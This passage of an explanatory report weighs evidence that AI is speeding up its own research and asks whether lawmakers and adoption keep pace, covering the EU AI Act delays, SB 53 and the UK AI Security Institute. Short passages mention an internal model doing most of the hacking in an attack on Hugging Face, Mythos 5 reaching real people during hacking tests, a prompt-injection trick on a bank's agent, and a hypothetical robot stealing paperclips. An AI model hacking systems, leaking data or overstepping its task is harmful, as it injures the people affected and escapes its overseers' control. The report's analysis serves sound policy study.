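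A pseudonymous writer offers one such interpretation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong that began in 2024. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's scores show a similar one-time change of pace in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale training for reasoning later. Epoch AI also links the earlier acceleration to reasoning models. One of the four measures it examined gave models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and Epoch found no acceleration on that measure.

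METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80% guess applies only to the current pace. If Anthropic was catching up on reasoning, its pace should settle at the new level, whereas a strong feedback loop should make it rise further. One year of scores is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI speeding up its own development. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's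 July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that assessment.

Cotra also writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This requires *a* to stay larger than *b*, which METR's estimate of the current pace cannot establish.

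Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the question into three links. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings make the first link look much stronger than he had believed, but they changed his mind less about the other two. He draws a strong conclusion about how soon AI will be able to automate its own research, but only a moderate one about whether progress would then keep accelerating.

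### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November OpenAI published how well its base models, which have only been pretrained, predict text they have not seen. The measure, called loss or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. Lower loss means better prediction. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

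Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in prediction is key to understanding progress in AI. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. He also thinks that AI could bring an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which would speed up AI's own development.

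*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models that OpenAI tested on the same held-out sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate, compared with more than three years at the old one.

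The record does not show why loss began to fall faster. A LessWrong contributor argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model of that period in similar terms. If this explanation is right, the fall in loss should slow again once the backlog is cleared. It fits the timing well, and nothing in the record favors the alternative that AI did the research.

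There are also doubts about the measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample was small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishes a loss curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, but notes that loss leaves out everything models learn after pretraining.

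Broader indices of capability show no such break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note of 5 December in which METR hypothesises that the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. Until someone tests this, a sevenfold acceleration in loss is weak evidence of a similar acceleration in what models can do, and even weaker evidence about the feedback loop.

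### Too few chips for the experiments

Agents can write the code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but each experiment needs chips to run on. Suppose an improvement takes ten months, with eight spent on thinking and coding and two on waiting for results. An AI system that does the thinking and coding ten times as fast cuts the total to 2.8 months. Another tenfold speedup saves only three more weeks, and the total can never fall below the two months of waiting. The value of *a* starts high and falls towards 1, so the loop accelerates at first and then fades.

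Better researchers might partly escape this limit by choosing more informative experiments or learning more from small ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour can replace computing power fairly well in their baseline model, but not in a second version that accounts for frontier experiments needing ever larger models. They could not determine from the data which version is right.

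METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Davidson argues that a doubling of speed rules out the strongest version of the objection, in which a shortage of computing power immediately cancels most of the benefit of extra labour. He considers a later bottleneck more plausible, and METR's evidence does not exclude it. In the ten-month example, progress can become at most five times as fast, so a company whose research had only doubled in speed might see no sign of the limit.

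Some of the best new methods may also work only in very large models, which would make them harder to find with small experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers shortages of data and of chips for training models, running them and doing experiments. It does not find the evidence for any of these shortages overwhelming, and it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

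### Ideas that pile up untested

When AI speeds up one stage of research, a later stage such as testing can become the bottleneck. If a laboratory goes from proposing and testing 10 hypotheses a month to proposing 30 and testing 15, it proposes three times as many as before but tests only 50% more, and its backlog grows by 15 a month.

An AI experiment is a computer program that an agent can start, monitor and repair, so testing ideas is easier to speed up in AI research than in a field like biology, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow. OpenAI's record number of experiments suggests that the company has sped up its testing to some extent. Deciding what the results mean is harder to speed up. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks. One of these tasks may be checking whether a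 new model is safe, which a company under pressure could be tempted to cut short.

### Whether current methods can get there

Newport argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, so talk of racing towards it is a fairy tale. He is right that no company has a design for it, but companies had no design for a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis either. They train larger models with better methods and find out afterwards what the models can do. Those who expect recursive self-improvement also think that AI will discover whatever is missing, so the fact that nobody knows how to build superintelligence today does not by itself refute them.

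Their answer has a weakness, though, because a method that has produced repeated surprises may still stop short of superintelligence, and no benchmark measures how far away that is. The results of 2026 show that AI research can succeed without a blueprint, but not that it will reach superintelligence. Newport's point remains a good reason to distrust precise dates.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed building AI around a world model instead, a learned simulation that lets a system predict the results of its actions. He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world to teach a machine common sense. In lectures he has also argued that language models accumulate errors. If each word has a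 probability *e* of introducing an error from which the model can't recover, an answer of *n* words is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% after 1,000 words and less than 1% after 5,000.

The mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence against the argument from errors. In November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that ran to 17 million lines, and a system that could not recover from its mistakes would not have completed it. Language models can revise their work, and in mathematics they can use a proof checker to find failed steps. LeCun's formula describes a model that writes straight through without revising, but the strongest systems no longer work that way.

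Progress from pretraining has not run out either. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads OpenAI's record as confirming this. But critics who thought they saw a plateau in 2024 and 2025 had reason to. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from reasoning and other later training.

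These results do not refute LeCun's argument about the physical world, because a proof requires no knowledge of how objects move. He may well be right about household robots. But AI research consists largely of reading, mathematics, programming and experiments on computers, where language models are strongest. They could therefore speed up AI research without acquiring the common sense LeCun has in mind, and they might help to invent the world model he wants.

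## Whether institutions are adapting too slowly

If AI speeds up its own development, governments will have less time to respond to each new capability. Insiders also argue that governments are slow to use the time they get. To manage AI, a government has to know what models can do, have the legal power to act, have staff and money, and act in time. Checking the insiders' claim means looking at each of these separately. For comparison, a food inspector who finds salmonella in a factory can close it the same day because a laboratory test detects the bacteria, a statute permits the closure, taxpayers fund the inspectors, and the visit takes place before the food reaches the shops. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a regulator that can ban any model but employs nobody who can test one has to rely on what the company tells it.

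### What governments can find out

Companies know far more about frontier models than governments do. A developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during development and how the model scored on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues report that developers keep much of this private. The leading companies also use internal models that are more capable than anything they sell. An internal research model did most of the hacking in the attack on Hugging Face, so a regulator that tested only released products would not have examined it.

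Few governments could close this gap by training their own models, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Testing a company's model is far cheaper, but it requires specialists and usually the company's cooperation. Even then, Bengio and colleagues point out that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use.

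Some of these problems have eased. Outside researchers can study capable models that anyone can download. China, the EU and the United States have also begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, disclosure and incident reporting, but these are too new for anyone to know how much they help.

### Rules tied to training compute

Lawmaking is slow even when legislators are well informed. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. This pacing problem can leave a rule out of date.

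Some laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to decide which models they cover. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26. Legislators had good reasons to choose this measure, because a company can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do, and for years the models trained with the most compute were generally the most capable.

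Reasoning models weakened that link. A developer can now get better results by letting a finished model do more computing each time it answers, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't count. Suppose a law covers models trained with at least 100 units of compute. If a 90-unit model that reasons at length outperforms a 110-unit model that answers at once, the law covers only the weaker model. A compute threshold is still useful despite this gap, because it catches the very largest training runs.

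*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes rules designed on the assumption that they will go out of date. Public bodies would set "if-then" triggers in advance, so that a new capability or a pattern of incidents automatically brings in stricter controls. They would also review the rules every three or six months. This would be faster than passing a new statute, which takes years. But a capability trigger works only if somebody notices that a model has the capability, and Xavier has not tested the scheme in practice.

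### Readiness in 24 countries

In November 2026 a group convened by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published a paper that tried to measure governments' readiness for the risks of frontier AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries, 13 of them high-income, on 22 indicators. These were split into 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. The researchers answered the questions from public information up to 31 August 2026, then placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator. They describe the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

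The tiers depend on action as well as written rules. For example, a country can reach the top two tiers on controlling how companies deploy AI only if its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. This table matches some of the indicators to the four parts of capacity.

| Part of capacity | Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|---|
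| Knowing | Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Knowing | Reporting of incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Legal power | Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Legal power | Control over deployment | About a fifth |
| Staff and money | Safety research, including national institutes and funding | Nearly half |
| Acting in time | Emergency response and review afterwards | About 40% |
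| Acting in time | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |

Governments have made more progress on writing rules than on testing or stopping AI systems. International work follows the same pattern. More than half of the countries have stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies, and 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to found another, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Far fewer have regular ways to warn each other of an incident or rehearse a joint response.

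These percentages probably understate capacity in some countries. A "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a secretive government scores badly even if it has prepared in private. Qiao and colleagues also leave out general cybersecurity and data-protection rules, although they count authorities' decisions against particular AI products. A country that manages AI mainly through its ordinary laws would therefore look less prepared than it is.

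The assessment also covers only one point in time, as the first in a planned annual series. It is good evidence that many countries have not yet built the protections that today's AI requires, but it cannot show whether those countries are falling further behind, because that would take at least two measurements.

### The EU AI Act, from proposal to postponement

The history of the EU's AI Act is better evidence of how quickly institutions adapt. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal mainly covered uses of AI. It would have banned a few and placed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations, after such models had become prominent.

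| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans begin to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes amendments, the Digital Omnibus |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the member states reach a deal |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
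| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement begins, and most transparency duties start to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for listed uses such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Act's main protections will therefore reach people who apply for jobs through an AI screening system more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed. Some will wait longer, because a company that lawfully put a system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design.

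The EU had the legal power to regulate AI well before it had the people and the technical detail to do so. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, gives two reasons for the new dates: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the duties. Companies need the standards to know how to show that they meet the Act's general requirements, for instance that a high-risk system be accurate enough for its purpose. The regulation also directs the Commission to give its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, "adequate human, financial and technical resources".

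The EU published the postponement in its official journal on 24 July, only nine days before the old deadline, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Until then, companies had to prepare for duties that most of them expected to be delayed.

The delay did not affect the parts of the Act that apply most directly to frontier models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) reports that the existing bans and the duties for general-purpose models remained in place. The AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the Act on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The postponement is therefore stronger evidence of slow adaptation to the risks of hiring software than to the risk of losing control of AI.

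### Sixteen months in doublings

The high-risk duties for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, a delay of 16 months. METR's latest estimate is that the time horizon of AI models doubles every 3.6 months. If that pace holds, the delay spans 16 / 3.6, or about 4.4 doublings, and

2^(16/3.6) ≈ 22.

Models would then be able to complete tasks about 22 times as long at the end of the delay as at the start. For AI in regulated products, where the delay is 12 months, the same calculation gives a tenfold increase. But at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, time horizons would grow only about fivefold in 16 months.

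None of these figures measures a rise in danger. METR's tasks come mostly from software and related fields, whereas the postponed duties cover uses such as hiring and credit. A program that unfairly marks down women's applications does the same damage in 2027 as in 2026, even if the newest model can finish longer programming tasks. In cybersecurity, too, a longer horizon does not reliably mean more danger, because harm also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well its targets defend themselves. Even a small gain could be very dangerous if it supplied the one step an attacker was missing. If defenders got the model first, a large gain might do little harm.

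The sum does measure how far the technology may move between the day legislators settle on a rule and the day it applies. The best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026. At METR's pace, it would reach about 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks, by December 2027. Guidance on human oversight written for day-long tasks might fit agents with that horizon badly.

No legislature could keep up with time horizons that double every 3.6 months. The European Commission was pleased with the speed of the Digital Omnibus, noting in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) that it had proposed the changes "only five months ago". Yet the amendments took eight months from proposal to entry into force, enough for time horizons to grow nearly fivefold at that rate. But many rules don't have to keep up. A speed limit works for cars of any horsepower because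 it restricts what drivers do, and a ban on discrimination in hiring similarly restricts what employers do. Slow lawmaking matters most for rules that depend on what models can do, such as compute thresholds and requirements for particular tests.

### California's SB 53

California moved faster with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first American law to address catastrophic risks from AI. But Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Newsom vetoed it that September. Counting from that first bill, California took almost two years to bring a law into force.

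SB 53's main duties apply to developers that exceed the compute threshold and earn at least $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for and protect against catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Companies must also report certain safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or immediately if people are in imminent physical danger. Separate provisions protect whistleblowers.

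The law deals with two of the weaknesses described above. It covers models that a company uses internally and never releases, so the state has some chance of learning about them. It also leaves the technical details to the companies. When testing methods change, a company can rewrite its framework without an amendment to the statute and publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. The state will review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

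This flexibility means that each company writes the standard it must meet. The law does not let California refuse permission for a model, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough for the main duties to apply. SB 53 increases the state's knowledge much more than its power to act, but a more demanding law might have been vetoed, as SB 1047 was.

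### When institutions moved quickly

Governments have in several cases gotten ahead of AI or caught up with it within months, so institutions are not always too slow.

Britain set up its AI Security Institute, under an earlier name, in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. By the end of 2024 it had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Qiao and colleagues note that the institute's first report on trends, in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems. In its July 2026 hacking tests, the institute used unfiltered models that ordinary customers could not get.

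The institute therefore does well on knowledge, but its early access depended on agreements with companies rather than a legal right, and it could not stop a release even if it found a danger. The July tests also showed a limit to its technical capacity, because its own design choices helped Mythos 5 reach real people and organisations. Testing dangerous models carries its own risks, and the staff who do it have to improve as fast as the models.

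The EU moved quickly to ban "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images without their consent. The European Parliament announced in mid-January 2026 that it would push for a ban, after an outcry over such images from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. On 18 March two of its committees voted for one by 101 to 9, Eunews reports. The ban became part of the Digital Omnibus and took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), less than 11 months after Parliament's announcement.

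This case was easy because the victims were identifiable, almost nobody defended the product, and a suitable bill was already on its way through Parliament. Compliance was also cheap for most companies. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* quotes Markéta Gregorová, who worked on the bill in the European Parliament, as saying that most AI providers already had measures against such images. The warnings about loss of control have none of these advantages. Nobody has yet suffered the feared catastrophe, experts dispute how likely it is, and preventing it could cost the leading companies a great deal.

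Even here, the law came after the harm had begun. Tech Policy Press found that enforcement powers were still missing and that national and EU authorities would have to coordinate their work. For a harm like this one, a late ban is much better than none, because each new image does further damage that a ban can prevent.

OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptographic methods with the help of their models, and US officials heard about the danger before the public did. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg (December 2026) summarises the report in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*.

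In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

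In this case the government had warning and, unusually, an agency with deep expertise in the subject. But it knew only because the companies chose to tell it, and they could decline the reported request. Even after a warning, if a weakness affects a widely used method, engineers still have to design a replacement and install it in many systems, which can take years. Goldwasser's point matters here because another laboratory may find the same weakness in the meantime and tell nobody.

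### Laws that already apply

Counting new AI laws makes institutions look slower than they are if older laws already address the problem, as in the invented country with no AI statute. The nudification case gives this objection some support. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) notes that criminal, privacy and platform laws also cover illegal deepfakes. The Commission opened an investigation under one of these, the Digital Services Act, in January, months before the new ban existed.

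EU legislators partly accept the argument. The Digital Omnibus lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements for a product if other product law already protects people equally well. It also moves AI in machinery largely out of the Act and into the EU's rules on machines.

Older laws have gaps that may go unnoticed until a new technology exposes them. The Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines, so it could cover Grok as part of X but not a stand-alone nudification app, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*. In Germany, making a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent was not yet a crime in itself when the campaign group AlgorithmWatch published *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Digital Omnibus,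 told Euronews (2026) that there was "perceived to be a lacuna in the law".

More generally, it can be hard to establish who is liable when AI causes harm. Suppose a stranger uses a cleverly worded message to trick a bank's AI customer-service agent into sending him people's account details. The bank bought the agent from a start-up, which had built it on a large company's model. The customers can sue, but they may not be able to prove whether the model, the start-up's software or the bank's settings were at fault, and the companies they are suing hold the evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts expect liability to be central to protecting victims, but they consider it uncertain whether existing frameworks are suitable. Agents add to the doubt because people oversee fewer of their actions.

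Existing law is good evidence against the claim that AI operates in a legal vacuum. It works best when a victim can identify both the harm and the person responsible, as with fraud, and less well when many parties contribute to the harm.

### The cost of haste

Slow lawmaking can also be careful, and the AI Act contains a rule that came too early. From February 2025 the Act required every company that provided or used AI to ensure that its staff knew enough about it. Within 18 months, legislators had concluded that such a strict duty did not suit every company and was a particular burden for small ones. They replaced it with a milder duty to support staff in learning.

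The high-risk duties can also be seen as rushed, because legislators set the starting date before the standards existed. But the Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, so it isn't clear that more time for debate would have helped. The problem was the order of the work, since standards bodies and national authorities needed to be ready before the duties began and were not.

The nudification ban suggests that a law can be passed quickly without being crude. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported the ban in *Addition to the AI Act* but warned that careless wording could catch legitimate uses. The final text exempts some medical uses, cartoonish depictions and images that the person shown has consented to. A company whose system isn't intended to produce banned images breaks the law only if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks reasonable safeguards.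 The ban has applied for only a few days, so it isn't yet known whether these distinctions work in practice.

Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to undo also applies to laws. The EU relaxed its training duty within a year and a half, and California built a yearly review into SB 53. Lawmakers can adopt rules like these early. A ban on a whole line of research, or a licensing system that only the largest companies can afford, would be harder to undo because powerful groups would soon have an interest in keeping it.

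### Delay by choice

Some delays are deliberate. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records that in March 2026 Parliament voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a package that included postponing the high-risk duties. The Commission presented the changes as part of its effort to make Europe more competitive. McNamara said the aim was legal certainty, "by extending certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. A legislature that can pass such amendments within eight months is capable of acting.

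Postponement may have been sensible. Without standards or authorities in place, imposing the duties in August 2026 would have cost companies money and given the public little protection. But earlier delays had limited legislators' options. If the standards had arrived on time, keeping the original date would have cost companies much less, and competitiveness would have been the only argument for postponement.

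The people a law is meant to protect have to wait whether the delay comes from a lack of resources or from a political choice, but the cause affects what would shorten the wait. More engineers and money could speed up late standards and fill empty posts at a regulator, but they would not sway a majority that prefers to give companies more time.

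## Whether slow adoption gives society time

Employers, hospitals and courts usually take years to change how they work. If AI spreads through them slowly, legislators may have more time to regulate it than the insiders think. The fifth premise of the insiders' argument is that AI will spread too quickly for legislators to act in time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the fullest case against this premise.

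*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society gradually and through many human decisions. The paper accepts that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but denies that this will transform the economy in a few years or that people need a technical breakthrough to stay in control.

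The word "normal" has annoyed people well outside the AI safety movement, such as Watters (2026) in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on AI in education. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they did not use the word to mean "mundane" or "predictable", and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

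### From methods to daily life

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt diffusion of innovations theory, which describes how new technologies spread. They divide the path from the laboratory to society into four stages. This table is based on Narayanan's slides from *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk about the essay.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
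| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps its users | Capable models are often unreliable |
| Early use | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Wider adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

In law, for example, a company might train a model that reads contracts well. Another company has to turn it into a product that does not invent court cases. Some lawyers then try it and learn when to trust it. Clients see much of the benefit only after firms have changed how they charge and courts have decided what they will accept. A model that scores higher on the bar exam does not speed up any of these later steps.

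Electricity is the main precedent for expecting AI's economic effects to take decades. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and organising workers differently.

The later stages also slow the earlier ones, because developers learn from use. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human in a few hours. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, as better cars collected better data, but this took more than two decades because the cars had to be safe on real roads at every step. Much of what office workers know is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each organisation.

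### Danger at the point of use

Because of the same chain, Narayanan and Kapoor look for danger mainly where people use AI, not where companies develop it. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether a marketer or a fraudster will send it, so they consider training models to refuse harmful requests a weak defence against determined criminals. They prefer email filters, secure browsers and trained staff, which work no matter who wrote the message.

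Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about loss of control. They say an organisation normally gives a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If a robot sent out for paperclips stole them because stealing was quicker, its owner would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory. They add that companies that neglect safety tend to suffer for it. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They concede that social media went differently, because its harms are hard to trace to a particular product and regulators were slow.

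They recommend methods from other kinds of engineering, such as giving an AI system only the access it needs and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, rather than having people approve every action it takes.

They are confident partly because they think few tasks are like chess, where a person can hardly improve on the computer's moves. On other tasks, they think people using AI will be about as capable as AI alone. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting elections. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply from 2026, points out that chess players once made the same claim. For years a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but since about 2013 the person has added nothing. After the proofs of 2026, mathematics looks like another exception. That doesn't refute the prediction about elections, but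 it makes the claim that such tasks are few less likely to be right than it seemed in 2025.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience, the capacity to take a shock and keep working. Their proposals include early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and help for defenders who want to use AI. Most of these would be useful whether or not AI turned out to be a normal technology.

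Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI. Such limits give more power to a few companies and governments, and the risks that worry them most come from people using AI for their own ends. Limits may also deprive defenders of good tools, and they make the shock more sudden if a capability leaks. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the choice is uncomfortable. Making models widely available would help society govern AI if it is a normal technology, as they believe, but it could release an uncontrollable technology if they are wrong.

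They have also grown more explicit about when they might be wrong. In the 2025 guide, they acknowledged in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be mistaken if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In the main text, they argued that better technical design could not remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as regulation. By July 2026 the exception had become more prominent. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still held that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

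In August Narayanan and Kapoor published early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, according to the list of their essays in *At a glance*. In October Narayanan discussed the framework on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). The title matches a distinction in the original essay, which defines power as the ability to change one's surroundings and credits humanity's power to its tools rather than its brains. A few weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A doubling of speed should make the exception seem less remote, though it is not a discontinuity.

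### A billion users

More than a billion people use AI, and Meta's agent Muse passed 10 million accounts in about six weeks. These numbers seem at first to refute the theory that AI spreads slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a product to everyone at once, but society changes only when people use it long enough, and for important enough tasks, to alter how they work. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months and then apparently took a year to reach 200 million. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users tried a reasoning model on any given day almost a year after OpenAI released the first one. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but much of that use was for tasks like transcribing notes. Only 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from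 11% a year earlier.

Narayanan's slides make the same point about office work. About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those figures imply that people were about 25% more productive while using it. The critical reply objects that such surveys miss companies that build AI into their own software, and probably the heaviest individual users too. The objection is fair, and stronger now that agents can work for hours without anyone typing.

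Muse's accounts are weak evidence for either side. Meta's app Threads also started extremely fast, by drawing on Instagram's users, and then disappointed. Surveys of how people work are more useful, and some suggest that people are using AI more heavily. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) reports that nearly half of 637 American and British scientists used AI every day, and that on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, or about a sixth of a 40-hour week. But scientists are unusually likely to adopt such tools early, and people are poor judges of how much time the tools save them.

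### More code, but not many more programs

Fast adoption should be easiest in software, because programmers started using agents early, their work is already digital, and a computer can test much of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share the firm later reversed did not rise.

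In the software industry, much of the increase in coding from AI does not reach the public. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

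This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works, and persuade people to use it. The gap may narrow as companies reorganise, as it eventually did after factories adopted electric power, but two years of better coding tools have not closed it.

The finding is less reassuring about AI companies themselves. A company that uses agents to improve its next model doesn't depend on public adoption, and it can reorganise its own research faster than a whole industry can. Its bottlenecks are experiments and checking, which might slow it much less.

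### The missing jobs

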